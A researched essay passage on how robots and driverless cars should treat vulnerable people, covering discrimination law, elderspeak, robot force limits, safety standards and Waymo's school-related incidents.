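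But in 1982 the company barred all women from these jobs unless they had medical proof that they couldn't have children, because several employees had become pregnant while their blood lead was above 30 micrograms per decilitre. The ban also covered jobs from which a woman could later transfer into lead work. Mary Craig chose sterilisation to keep her job. Elsie Nason, who was 50 and divorced, lost pay when the company moved her. Donald Penney, who wanted to become a father, asked for a leave of absence to lower his lead level, and the company refused.

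The workers' union, the UAW, sued. Two lower courts sided with the company, but in March 1991 all nine Supreme Court justices voted to reverse. Blackmun, writing for five of them, held that the policy discriminated by sex despite the company's good intentions. Only women had to prove that they were infertile, although there was evidence that lead also damages men's reproductive systems. The union had emphasized that evidence, according to *A Reallocation of Rights in Industries with Reproductive Health Hazards*.

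An employer may treat the sexes differently if sex is a "bona fide occupational qualification", a genuine requirement of the job. Blackmun held that such a requirement must concern a person's ability to do the work, and fertile women made batteries as well as anyone else. An employer couldn't exclude a woman because the job endangered her. It could sometimes exclude her to protect other people, but only if their safety was central to the business, as passengers' safety is to an airline. Blackmun left decisions about future children to the parents.

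The ban also affected far more women than it could have helped. Blackmun cites national figures showing that about 9% of fertile women became pregnant each year. At that rate, the company excluded about 11 women for each one who would become pregnant. In detection terms, the policy had no misses, but about nine in ten of the women it flagged were false alarms, and each could lose a job. The earlier break-even calculation would be badly wrong here if C included only the employer's costs and not the women's losses.

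Justice White agreed that the company should lose at this stage but thought the majority had gone too far. He argued that a similar policy might be lawful if an employer needed it to avoid heavy damages, since a mother's signature on a warning doesn't usually stop her child from suing later. Blackmun replied that liability seemed remote if the employer had warned the woman and not been negligent. He added that the US workplace-safety agency had found no basis for excluding women and relied on protections for the whole workforce.

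Britain took the opposite approach. Its Control of Lead at Work Regulations 2002 barred women who could have children from some battery-making jobs, and required employers to take them off lead work at half the blood-lead level that applied to most other adults. That is a graded threshold based on sex, and it excluded women from work that men could continue, which the American court refused to let an employer do.

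### If a robot slows, refuses or withdraws

The Johnson Controls ruling covers employers, so it matters most for women who work alongside robots. Suppose a warehouse robot hands parts to packers and slows down for any woman its software classifies as possibly pregnant. As a result, one of these women packs fewer boxes than her colleagues and misses a bonus. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee who challenges a transfer must show some harm to her terms of employment, but the harm need not be serious. A lost bonus might well meet that standard, but she would struggle to show any harm if the robot only passed 20 centimetres farther away from her.

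A robot that wouldn't work with a pregnant worker, or kept her out of an aisle, would come much closer to what Johnson Controls did. The employer couldn't defend this as just a precaution. It would face less legal risk if it limited the force of contact with everyone's abdomen, told workers about any remaining risk and let a pregnant worker ask for a slower robot.

Congress has since written much of this into law. The Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, in force since June 2023, requires most employers to make reasonable accommodations for a worker's known limitations related to pregnancy. It also forbids them from imposing an accommodation she hasn't agreed to through discussion, or forcing her to take leave if another reasonable accommodation would let her work.

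Customers have weaker protection in some places. Britain's Equality Act 2010 lets a business refuse a service to a pregnant woman if it reasonably believes the service would endanger her and it also refuses people with other physical conditions for the same kind of reason. A fairground can turn her away from a roller coaster on this basis, and the operator of a ride-on robot might use the same exception. But an automated guess that she is pregnant, based on the shape of her coat in a camera image, would be poor grounds for a reasonable belief, especially if staff could have told her about the risk and let her decide.

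### Choosing victims and taking care

Two European expert groups seem to disagree about whether self-driving cars may treat vulnerable people differently. Rule 9 of Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) forbids any distinction by age, gender or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. In 2021, Germany added a similar ban to its Road Traffic Act, which doesn't allow autonomous vehicles to weigh lives by personal characteristics when they can't avoid endangering someone.

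*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2020 report by a European Commission expert group, recommends that cars help reduce inequalities in risk. It compares each group's share of harm with its share of time on the road. If cyclists accounted for 5% of that time and 15% of deaths, for example, regulators could require manufacturers to show how their cars reduced the risk to cyclists, perhaps by slowing down or leaving more room. The report suggests that the same could apply to young children, whose movements are hard to predict, to wheelchair users, and to blind people, who may not hear an electric car.

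Rule 9 and the 2020 recommendation conflict less than they seem to. Rule 9 is about choosing between victims when a crash is unavoidable, as when a car can hit either an old man or a young woman. The 2020 recommendation is about taking care of each person beforehand, so that nobody has to make such a choice. Rule 5 of the German rules also requires this kind of care, because it says cars must drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. The expert group doubts that a car may ever actively choose which individual to hit. It also stresses that giving cyclists more room doesn't mean valuing their lives more highly than other people's.

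A robot in a corridor almost never has to choose between victims, because it can usually stop. Rule 9 is therefore not a reason against slowing down for the old man. It also doesn't settle whether designers should label pedestrians by age or gender, as the researchers behind the child crash tests proposed, because the commission objected specifically to using such labels to choose between victims.

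### When room for one person is risk for another

The distinction is harder to maintain when protecting one person puts someone else in more danger. Suppose a car must pass between a child on the kerb and a cyclist. The table gives invented numbers of injuries per 100 million such passes.

| Driving policy | Children injured | Cyclists injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 6 | 4 | 10 |
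| Same room for both | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| More room for the child | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Much more room for the child | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The European expert group would probably allow a car to give the child more room. It sets three conditions: the car must be able to detect the vulnerable group reliably, that group's risk must be high for the time it spends on the road, and the total harm to any other group must not rise above its current level. Cyclists would still be safer than they are with human drivers. But if the car gave the child much more room, cyclists would be worse off than they are now, and the policy would fail the third condition.

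The German commission's reasoning points to a stricter answer. It thought that programming a car to minimise the number of victims could be justified if this reduced every road user's risk equally. The commission was discussing unavoidable accidents, but if the same test applied to ordinary driving, the car would have to leave the same room for both. This would prevent two injuries in each group, but more people would be injured in total, and the child would still face twice the cyclist's risk.

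If a manufacturer's cars give children more room than cyclists, it can expect to injure one more cyclist and two fewer children over 100 million passes than if it had treated them alike, even though nobody chooses a particular cyclist to injure. The distinction between taking extra care and choosing victims therefore holds only when the people affected can be identified. The expert group concedes that it may be hard to say when ordinary risk management becomes a dilemma.

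Whether the policy benefits cyclists depends on what it is compared with. They are safer than they would be around human drivers, but less safe than they would be around a car that leaves everyone equal room. Even if cyclists as a whole are safer than before, some may face a higher risk, such as a cyclist who passes a school every day.

A robot that swerves to avoid an old man may come closer to a girl on the other side of the corridor. This is a good reason to slow down instead. Slowing down normally lowers the risk to both, though someone walking behind may bump into the robot.

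### Talking to old people like babies

Careful treatment can itself do harm, and the best evidence comes from how people speak to the old. Elderspeak is simplified speech that resembles baby talk, typically with short sentences, a high, sing-song voice, pet names such as "my dear", and "we" instead of "you". *Understanding Elderspeak* (Shaw, Gordon and Williams, 2020), a review of 83 articles, concluded that signs of old age or impairment trigger it. Elderspeak therefore often starts with the kind of inference from appearance that a robot would make.

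Most older patients seem to dislike elderspeak. In *Elderspeak from the perspective of hospitalised geriatric patients*, Friedland, Schönenberg and colleagues (2026) showed 45 patients, aged 82 on average, two videos of the same nursing scenes, one with normal speech and one with elderspeak. Forty preferred the nurse who spoke normally, one preferred elderspeak and four had no preference. On a scale from 1 to 5, the patients' average agreement that they would feel disrespected was 1.2 for normal speech and 4.0 for elderspeak. The study excluded people with dementia. The elderspeak video also combined several speech habits, so the study can't show whether slow speech alone would have offended anyone.

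In people with dementia, elderspeak often goes together with resistance to care, such as pushing a nurse away. *Elderspeak Communication* (Williams, Herman and colleagues, 2009) analysed 80 videotaped episodes with 20 nursing-home residents, and later researchers cite it as showing that elderspeak doubled the likelihood of resistance. *Elderspeak communication and pain severity as modifiable factors to rejection of care* (2022) studied 88 encounters with 16 hospital patients and found that a 10% reduction in elderspeak was associated with 77% lower odds that the patient would reject care (plausible range 32% to 97%). Resistance may also partly cause elderspeak, because a nurse may start coaxing a patient who is already resisting.

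A randomised trial gives somewhat better evidence of cause. In *A Communication Intervention to Reduce Resistiveness in Dementia Care* (2017), researchers assigned 13 nursing homes to either staff training on avoiding elderspeak or a control group. Elderspeak fell by 14 percentage points, from about 35% of the recorded time, and resistance fell by 15 points, from about 36%. In the trial's statistical model, the drop in elderspeak accounts for only about 6 of those 15 points. The researchers randomised the training, not elderspeak itself, so even this estimate could partly reflect other changes in staff behaviour.

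García (2026), in *The two faces of elderspeak*, reports that elderspeak's shorter sentences, repetition and slower speech can make instructions easier to follow, but its exaggerated tone tends to make the listener feel belittled. Even a complicated sentence can sound condescending in a sing-song voice. A person's needs also change, and someone with severe dementia may need prompts that would have insulted them a few years earlier. García recommends fitting speech to a person's hearing, vocabulary and processing speed rather than to their age.

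### Robots that adapt to age

Robot designers have already tried adapting speech to age. *Hospitable Travel Agent Dialogue Robot* (2022) describes a robot that spoke more politely to customers aged 40 or over, and more slowly and in a lower voice to those over 60. The lower voice was sensible, since elderspeak is usually higher in pitch. *Industry case studies of adapting TTS for smooth interactions* (2026) includes a trial of adapted speech with 27 residents of an American care home, whose average age was 83.5. There were far fewer complaints that the robot was hard to understand, but some residents still found it too fast, and at times too high-pitched, so one setting evidently doesn't suit all old people.

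There seems to be little direct evidence on whether people find such robots patronising, but the language models that run many newer robots are some cause for concern. Ambilduke and colleagues found that speech models consistently stereotyped female and elderly speakers. Telling a model the speaker's age or sex in writing made the stereotyping worse. Much of it remained when the models received a transcript instead of a voice, so it probably comes from the underlying language model. A designer should therefore give the model the instruction "speak more slowly" instead of the label "elderly woman".

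Ambilduke and colleagues consider it proper to adapt to someone's age or sex only if the user has asked for it. Their benchmark includes separate answers for children, whose understanding is still developing, but not for older people, because that would have required assumptions about their abilities. This standard is stricter than García's, and it would stop a robot from slowing its speech for a deaf man who was too embarrassed to ask. A robot could slow down when someone says "Pardon?", which requires no guess about age.

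Stereotypes can also affect whom a robot asks for help and whom it helps. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) describes tests in which a robot chooses, from people's personal characteristics, whom to ask to carry a heavy box or whom to help first in a hotel lobby. It cautions that such choices are problematic without a reason such as a need for disability support. A robot that never asks an old man to lift anything may protect his back, but if he is strong and wants to help, it only treats him as useless.

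### Treating everyone like a healthy adult

Ignoring people's differences can also be unfair, and not only to the old man. A single limit based on all the healthy volunteers in Mainz would expose a larger share of the women than of the men to pain, because the women's pain thresholds were lower.

Under British and EU law, a rule that applies to everyone can be indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and whoever applies it can't justify it. In *Thlimmenos v. Greece* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state can also discriminate by failing, without good reason, to treat people differently when their situations are significantly different. The case was about a criminal record, but the argument fits the robot in the corridor well. An operator who sets a single limit suited to sturdy people can't claim to be fair just because the robot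 applies it to everyone. The operator could meet the objection by lowering the limit either for frail people or for everyone.

### Accommodation and restriction

Disability law addresses much the same problem by distinguishing help that a person can refuse from limits that someone else imposes. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for disabled workers, usually after the worker asks. Under the Act, nobody has to accept an accommodation they don't want. A quiet mode that the teenager can switch on is an accommodation in this sense, but a rule that keeps him out of the corridor while the robot is working is a restriction, even if it is meant to protect his ears.

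An employer can still impose some restrictions for safety, but it must show that the worker poses a "direct threat", meaning a significant risk of substantial harm that no reasonable accommodation would remove. In *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. Echazabal* (2002), the Supreme Court held that this can include a threat to the worker himself. Mario Echazabal had hepatitis C, and Chevron had refused to employ him at an oil refinery because its doctors thought the chemicals there would damage his liver further.

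The decision gives employers more room than *Johnson Controls* does to protect workers from risks to their own health or safety, but employers must assess the individual's actual condition, using current medical knowledge or the best objective evidence. A frailty score from two seconds of video would fall far short of that standard. American rules for shops and other businesses open to the public are stricter still. Their direct-threat exception covers only danger to other people, and safety requirements must rest on actual risks, not on stereotypes or generalisations about disabled people.

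In Britain, businesses that serve the public must anticipate what disabled customers will need and make reasonable adjustments in advance. For example, a robot's operator can fit a quieter chime or program the robot to wait at narrow doors before any disabled customer asks. The law also lets businesses treat disabled people more favourably than others, so a robot may give a wheelchair user extra room without discriminating against everyone else.

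The same behaviour can be an accommodation or a restriction, depending on whether the person can change it. A care robot that carries a resident's tea slowly at her request is helping her, but one that refuses to bring her hot tea because she is 85 has taken a decision away from her. The German commission gives a similar example, in which robots may lay out patients' medicines but must not force patients to take them.

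Adults can refuse protection only for themselves. An old man can tell a robot to stop talking slowly or let it move faster beside his own chair, but he can't accept a harder collision on behalf of the woman walking behind him. A four-year-old can't sensibly waive any protection, so adults routinely restrict small children to keep them safe, and few people would call it discrimination if a robot did the same.

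## What does one cautious threshold for everyone cost?

A single cautious threshold limits the robot little if people are rarely near it, or if a better design makes every contact gentler. It limits the robot a lot in a crowded corridor, and it can be dangerous when the robot has to hold someone up or wake them. The best figures come from industrial arms that adapted to their own speed and mass, or to the body part they might hit. Nobody seems to have measured how much time a robot would save by adapting to each person's vulnerability.

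### What a single limit avoids

A robot with one force limit for everyone doesn't need to estimate anyone's age or health, so it can't get that estimate wrong or leak it. If the limit is low enough, it also protects people whose vulnerability isn't visible, such as a woman on warfarin or a man with undiagnosed osteoporosis.

A single limit is also easier to test. An inspector can drive the robot into a force gauge and compare the reading with the limit. With a graded threshold, the inspector would also have to test the vulnerability detector on a large number of people, and probably repeat that test after each software update.

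*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot making 10,000 movements a day still makes 100 mistakes if it acts as intended 99% of the time. A detector that chose the force limit for each movement would add its own errors. A fixed limit still holds when the robot's main software fails, if separate, simpler controls enforce it.

The designer still has to decide whom the limit should protect. A limit that is safe for everyone with severe haemophilia might not let the robot touch anybody. Nobody has published contact limits for frail people, so a designer who sets a single threshold to protect them also has to guess its value.

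### Four settings for a robot's skin

In *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction*, Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2024) fitted an industrial arm with 11 pads that detect contact through changes in air pressure. They compared four ways to set how hard a touch had to be before the arm reacted.

The simplest of the four methods used the most sensitive setting everywhere. Another made only the upper arm, which moves more slowly, less sensitive. The other two estimated 25 times a second how hard each part of the arm would hit a hand, and made a pad less sensitive when the estimate was low. One used a rough rule for the arm's moving mass, and the other calculated it from the arm's posture.

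In each run, the arm performed a mock pick-and-place task and hit an experimenter once while the experimenter held a force gauge. It either stopped on contact or moved away.

| Sensitivity of the skin | Collisions that triggered a reaction | Average time, stopping | Average time, moving away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same everywhere | 100% | 9.96 s | 9.98 s |
| Fixed for each part of the arm | 86% | 9.20 s | 9.22 s |
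| Adapted to speed | 63% | 8.04 s | 8.06 s |
| Adapted to speed and posture | 35% | 7.28 s | 5.97 s |

The most adaptive setting cut the average run time by 27% when the arm stopped and by 40% when it moved away. But Rustler and colleagues added five seconds to every run in which the arm reacted, because an operator often has to restart a robot after a collision. Avoiding these penalties accounts for about 3.2 of the 3.3 seconds saved on average. If the arm hit someone in only one run out of 100, the adaptive setting would cut the average run time by less than 1%.

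The arm was cautious partly because its program overestimated the arm's mass. With the rough rule for estimating mass, the program predicted forces of 276 to 293 newtons in a set of test impacts, but the gauge measured only 74 to 125. When the program used the arm's posture instead, its predictions fell to between 82 and 242 newtons. A designer can make this correction without knowing anything about the person.

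The adaptive settings could still be worse for a frail person. They left the person's force limit at 280 newtons, the industrial value for a brief knock to the hand, and the arm often kept moving after a mild collision. A packer might not mind that, but an unsteady old man may need the robot to stop at the first touch.

### The price in speed

Zanella and colleagues calculated how fast another industrial arm, the Franka Emika Panda, could move under the limits in ISO/TS 15066. The table shows how the permitted speed, in metres per second, falls as the designer adds worst-case assumptions. The two middle rows apply Zanella and colleagues' percentages to the speeds in the top row.

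| Assumptions | Chest | Hand | Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body part and robot's mass known, person free to recoil | 1.55 | 2.21 | 0.22 |
| Rough estimate of the robot's mass | 0.88 | 1.99 | 0.15 |
| Person may also be trapped | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Robot may also hit the face | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With all the worst-case assumptions, the arm can move at only 5% to 12% of its adapted speed near parts of the body other than the head. These are calculated speed limits, not measured task times, so a whole task would slow down less if the arm spends much of its time gripping objects.

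None of these assumptions is about the person's age or health. The permitted speed is proportional to the force limit, so halving the limit for everyone would halve every figure in the table. With the limit halved, an arm that met the conditions in the top row could still move at 0.77 metres per second near someone's chest. This is more than seven times the speed permitted under healthy-adult limits with worst-case assumptions about everything else.

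A designer can therefore make up for a low single threshold by giving the robot better information about the situation. This could also protect the four-year-old girl in the corridor. If the robot's edge is level with her face, the stricter face limit applies, even if the software hasn't identified her as a child. But the robot has to detect her and track her head reliably. Zanella and colleagues report that most industrial sites still use fixed limits, partly because tracking isn't reliable enough and partly because smaller companies prefer simple, cheap systems.

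### How much longer a delivery takes

A wheeled robot can use a single cautious threshold without crawling through an empty building, because it only has to slow down near people. If it normally travels r times as fast as it does near people, and people are nearby for a share f of the route, the trip takes

1 + f(r − 1)

times as long as it would with nobody around. If people are nearby for 10% of the route, halving the speed near them adds 10% to the trip, and cutting it to a tenth adds 90%. If people are nearby for 80% of the route, the same cuts make the trip 1.8 and 8.2 times as long. A moderately cautious robot is therefore cheap to run in a quiet building, but a very cautious one may be useless in a crowded hospital.

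A slow robot can also get in people's way. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, residents of care facilities were willing to let a robot overtake them as long as it didn't push them aside. Suppose a resident walks at 0.4 metres per second and the robot has to gain two metres to get past. At 0.9 metres per second, the robot passes in four seconds. At 0.5, it takes 20 seconds and occupies part of the corridor beside him while he walks eight metres.

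### Too gentle to help

A therapist in the same study wanted a robot that residents could lean on for support. Supporting a third of a 70-kilogram man's weight requires an upward force of about 230 newtons. If the robot held him by the chest, this would exceed the 140 newtons that ISO/TS 15066 permits for lasting contact there. The specification doesn't apply to care robots, but a robot designed to its limit might let him fall. Lowering the limit to protect people with brittle bones would weaken the robot further, although a fall would injure them most.

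There is also little guidance on how hard a robot may hold someone. Zanella and colleagues say current standards pay limited attention to prolonged contact, such as physically guiding a person. Repeated loads could strain joints and muscles even if no single push exceeded a collision limit.

If a robot has to wake people during a fire, an alarm quiet enough to be comfortable for someone with hyperacusis may not wake an 80-year-old man who has taken out his hearing aids. A painfully loud alarm may be better even for the person with hyperacusis, because they need to get out too.

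Staff may also stop using a robot that is too cautious. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) describes these homes as cluttered, constantly changing and short of technical support. If a robot halts at every trolley until someone restarts it, nurses may reasonably put it away. It then can't hurt anyone, but a nurse may injure her back lifting a resident alone when the robot could have helped.

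### When stopping is not safe

A wheeled robot or an arm bolted to the floor can usually stop safely. A two-legged robot has to keep balancing, so it may fall if someone cuts the power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap" and finds that existing machinery standards don't resolve it. A columnist describes in Mint's *All alone with a robot* a humanoid that lost its remote connection at a Beijing show in 2026, collapsed and kept moving until technicians pinned it down to switch it off.

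ISO is working on a standard for industrial robots that must actively balance to stay upright. In ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* (2026), Carole Franklin of the American automation trade association A3 says that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are involved and that publication is planned for about May 2028.

Even a stable robot can do harm by stopping. If an arm freezes while pressing someone's hand against a table, the hand stays trapped. If the arm backs away, it releases the hand but may hit someone behind it. Rustler and colleagues tried both reactions, but only with a hand that was free to move.

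A ban on all contact would be simpler, but it would rule out much of what people want robots to do. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, the roboticist Melonee Wise explains that mobile robots in factories stay safe mainly by avoiding contact, whereas a humanoid's main purpose is to touch and handle things.

A designer can avoid many of these conflicts by setting separate limits for different tasks. A robot could have a low force limit for accidental bumps, a higher one for catching someone and a loud alarm for fires, and apply the same three settings to everybody. The conflict over the chime would remain, because no single volume is cautious for both the teenager and an old man who is hard of hearing.

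### What the service-robot standards cover

ISO 13482, the main international standard for service robots, was first published in 2014 as *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*. ISO acknowledged in it that there were no comprehensive, internationally recognised pain or injury limits for collisions.

ISO registered the final draft of a new edition of ISO 13482 in July 2025. In June 2026 it still listed the draft as awaiting approval, with the 2014 edition in force. By August, the testing company Intertek was already using the name "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, which advertises a webinar on the changes.

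The draft that ISO circulated in 2024 generally has designers deal with a hazard by first changing the robot's design, then adding safeguards, and finally informing users. It also warns them that data in two older machinery standards may not suit a robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". One of these standards, ISO 13855, helps engineers decide how far from a machine a sensor must detect someone. It normally assumes that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. If a machine takes half a second to stop, the sensor must detect a person walking at that speed at least 0.8 metres away. For a child running at 3 metres per second, the distance would be 1.5 metres.

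ISO is also drafting common requirements for industrial and service robots in *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft as of April 2026. The draft says to expect people of "any age or ability" around service robots. Its scope excludes noise, so it won't give designers a volume limit to protect the teenager.

### Whose body sets the limit?

Critics have found gaps in ISO 13482. In *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* (2021), Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard called for a new standard for robots in public places. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of robots meant to improve people's wellbeing, finds that the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 doesn't appear to address psychological and emotional safety. The 2024 draft does have a clause on mental stress. Participants in the study also wanted developers to test wellbeing robots on a diverse range of people.

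In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, criticises the new edition of the standard. His main concern is hazards that arise because a person and a robot react to each other, as when someone changes direction to avoid the robot and it changes direction too. He says the standard recognises such hazards but has no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for them.

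This criticism would be too strong if applied to the whole standard. The 2024 draft includes performance requirements for safety functions and an example of how to test braking distance. Enforcement normally comes from regulators or customers who demand certification, not from ISO. But Lee is right that a braking test can't show whether a frail person will step back safely when the robot approaches.

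Lee also asks whose way of walking and whose idea of acceptable risk should set the baseline. He points out that older adults aren't systematically represented in the groups that write the standard, though they are often the intended users of care robots. This matters especially for a single threshold, because if a committee bases it on healthy adults, the old man gets too little protection every time he meets the robot. An imperfect detector would recognise him sometimes.

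### Making the robot gentler for everyone

A designer can make a single threshold less restrictive by building a robot that hits less hard at the same speed. In the spring model used earlier, reducing the robot's effective mass from 15 to 5 kilograms lowers the peak force on an adult's chest by 36%, but by only 23% for the child.

Designers can use lighter parts, and Zanella and colleagues add that some arms have enough joints to be positioned with less mass behind a likely collision.

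Padding helps most where the body is stiff. Suppose a pad is as stiff as an adult's chest, at 25 newtons per millimetre, and thick enough not to flatten completely. The pad and the body then act like two springs placed end to end.

| Part of the body | Stiffness (N/mm) | Stiffness with the pad (N/mm) | Reduction in peak force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the hand | 75 | 18.8 | 50% |
| Chest | 25 | 12.5 | 29% |
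| Abdomen | 10 | 7.1 | 15% |

The pad is therefore less useful for a pregnant woman's abdomen than for a worker's hand. But it doesn't have to identify either person, just as the weaker airbags of the late 1990s protected children without detecting them.

Rounded shapes also help by spreading force over more skin. Zanella and colleagues calculate that doubling the contact area from one to two square centimetres doubles the permitted speed if pressure sets the limit, though Behrens and Pliske found that the benefit levels off for large areas. A rounded robot can lose this benefit when it picks up a fork or a sharp-cornered tray.

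### Falls, noise and words

Padding makes a blow less painful, but in the simple model it doesn't reduce the shove that follows. An adult hit by a 15-kilogram robot is moving at 27% of the robot's speed at impact when the force peaks, however soft the robot is. If the robot's mass is 5 kilograms, this falls to 11%. A light robot is therefore safer for an unsteady man if it bumps into him, but it may tip over when he leans on it. A skin that stops the wheels on contact can keep the robot from pushing him further, but it won't help if he trips over the robot.

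Quieter motors and wheels benefit almost everyone, but a warning has to be loud enough to hear. A robot could measure the background noise and chime only slightly louder. This would spare the teenager some discomfort in a quiet corridor, but the robot would still have to chime loudly in a noisy canteen.

Softer materials don't make a robot's words less hurtful. A delivery robot that only needs people to move out of its way can use one polite phrase for everybody and lose almost nothing. A companion robot that holds real conversations can't be limited to a few safe phrases. If its designer banned all talk of death to avoid upsetting anyone, it would have to change the subject whenever a widow wanted to talk about her husband's death.

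## Can places or people's own declarations replace inference?

A machine can respond to a school gate or a badge by being gentler than usual, without judging anyone's body. But their absence is a poor reason to be rougher, because most places have no sign and many vulnerable people never declare anything. Context cues and declarations therefore work best when the machine's default is already fairly cautious.

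### Rules that come with a place

A school zone is a stretch of road near a school with a lower speed limit, often only at certain hours. A car can follow the limit using a map and a clock, without estimating anyone's age. The limit also protects children the car hasn't detected, and detection software misses children more often than adults. It slows every driver, but driving 200 metres at 15 miles an hour (24 km/h) instead of 25 (40 km/h) takes only about 12 seconds longer.

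A school bus provides a similar cue wherever it stops. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, explains that every US state requires drivers in both directions to stop for a stopped school bus on a two-lane road without a median, though the rules for wider roads vary. The bus has flashing red lights and a stop sign that swings out from its side, so drivers don't have to guess whether children are about to cross.

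There is good evidence that slowing everyone down in one place can protect children. Chris Grundy and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2009 that London's 20-mph zones were associated with a fall of about 42% in road casualties, with the largest effect among younger children. Those zones usually had speed humps, which slow even drivers who ignore the sign, whereas software has to follow the cue without a physical barrier to enforce it.

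### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl outside her school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but can't regulate, describes the crash in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The taxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned the corner. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road, passing between it and the large SUV ahead.

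The taxi was going 17 mph (27 km/h). According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), it detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before it touched her. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. Waymo estimates, using its own model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has less than a fifth as much energy at 6 mph as at 14 mph, so if the model is right, the fast reaction made a large difference.

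The taxi was also below the 25-mph speed limit there. But a 15-mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier, a distance the taxi would cover in 1.6 seconds. The children, the parked cars and the crossing guard were still relevant just beyond that zone.

A rough calculation suggests that the taxi might not have hit her at all if it had been going 2 mph slower. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over every metre. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square from 289 to 36, a drop of 253. At 15 mph the square is only 225, so a car that began to brake equally hard at the same distance from the girl would have stopped before reaching her, with about a tenth of its braking distance to spare. That is a thin margin, and a slower taxi would have reached the spot a little later, when she might have been somewhere else. Still, a little caution beforehand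 might have helped as much as the very fast reaction.

### Quick reactions and early caution

Waymo's model driver is sober and always looking in the right direction. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared it with the company's software in simulations of 16 conflicts based on fatal crashes in Arizona. The software prevented 12 of the collisions, and the model driver prevented 10. They point out that no human driver is this consistently attentive, so the model driver is a demanding standard.

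However, the standard covers only reactions. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish avoiding a conflict from responding to one, and their simulations test the response. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo can make the standard stricter by choosing a shorter response time for the model driver, much like picking a quicker person from the population. The figure of 14 mph depends on the response time chosen and on the assumption that the human driver would also have been doing 17 mph when the girl appeared.

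Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, rejects that assumption. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026), he argues that a careful driver would have adjusted to the risk before any child came into view, because a child stepping out between cars is an ordinary event at drop-off. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he suggests that such a driver might have taken another route. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road-safety agency NHTSA, wants Waymo to release its video so that outsiders can see what the girl was doing beforehand.

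Some local parents saw the collision differently. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* quotes Leonora Camner of a street-safety group, who considers speeding and distracted human drivers the greater danger. She would welcome more Waymo cars, along with lower speed limits. Her position is compatible with Koopman's, since a car can be better than most drivers and still go too fast for that street at that hour.

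On 28 January, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the taxi "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). That question concerns the context cue, so a fast reaction doesn't answer it. NHTSA also asked how the cars recognise school zones, children and groups of children, but the public copy of Waymo's reply omits the answers. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB seems to have published a conclusion by early December 2026.

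### Robotaxis that passed stopped school buses

The school-bus cases are more troubling because a school bus letting children off is such a clear cue. NHTSA opened its first inquiry in October 2025, after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus that was doing so. Blad reports that by late January 2026, schools in Austin, Texas, had recorded 23 violations and schools in Atlanta had recorded nine, though no one was hurt.

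In many of these cases the cars had detected the bus. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), an older software feature kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted what other vehicles would do, it could classify a car that had correctly stopped for a bus as blocking it, and the car would drive on. Waymo changed the software so that staying stopped took priority, and had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. It formally declared a recall in December.

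The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

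The first failure came from a competing rule, and this one came from a person overruling a car that was already responding correctly. A designer could prevent both by making the cautious response hard to cancel, for example by requiring the car to wait until its own cameras show that the arm has folded back. That could leave the car stuck behind a broken-down bus, but a long delay is much better than running over a child.

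Human drivers also break this rule often. Blad cites an estimate of 42 million violations a year in the United States, and quotes Waymo's safety chief as confident that its cars do better than people. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimates that the cars do perhaps ten times worse. Settling this would require a count of the stopped buses each group meets, but Waymo's public statement gives only "thousands" of encounters a week.

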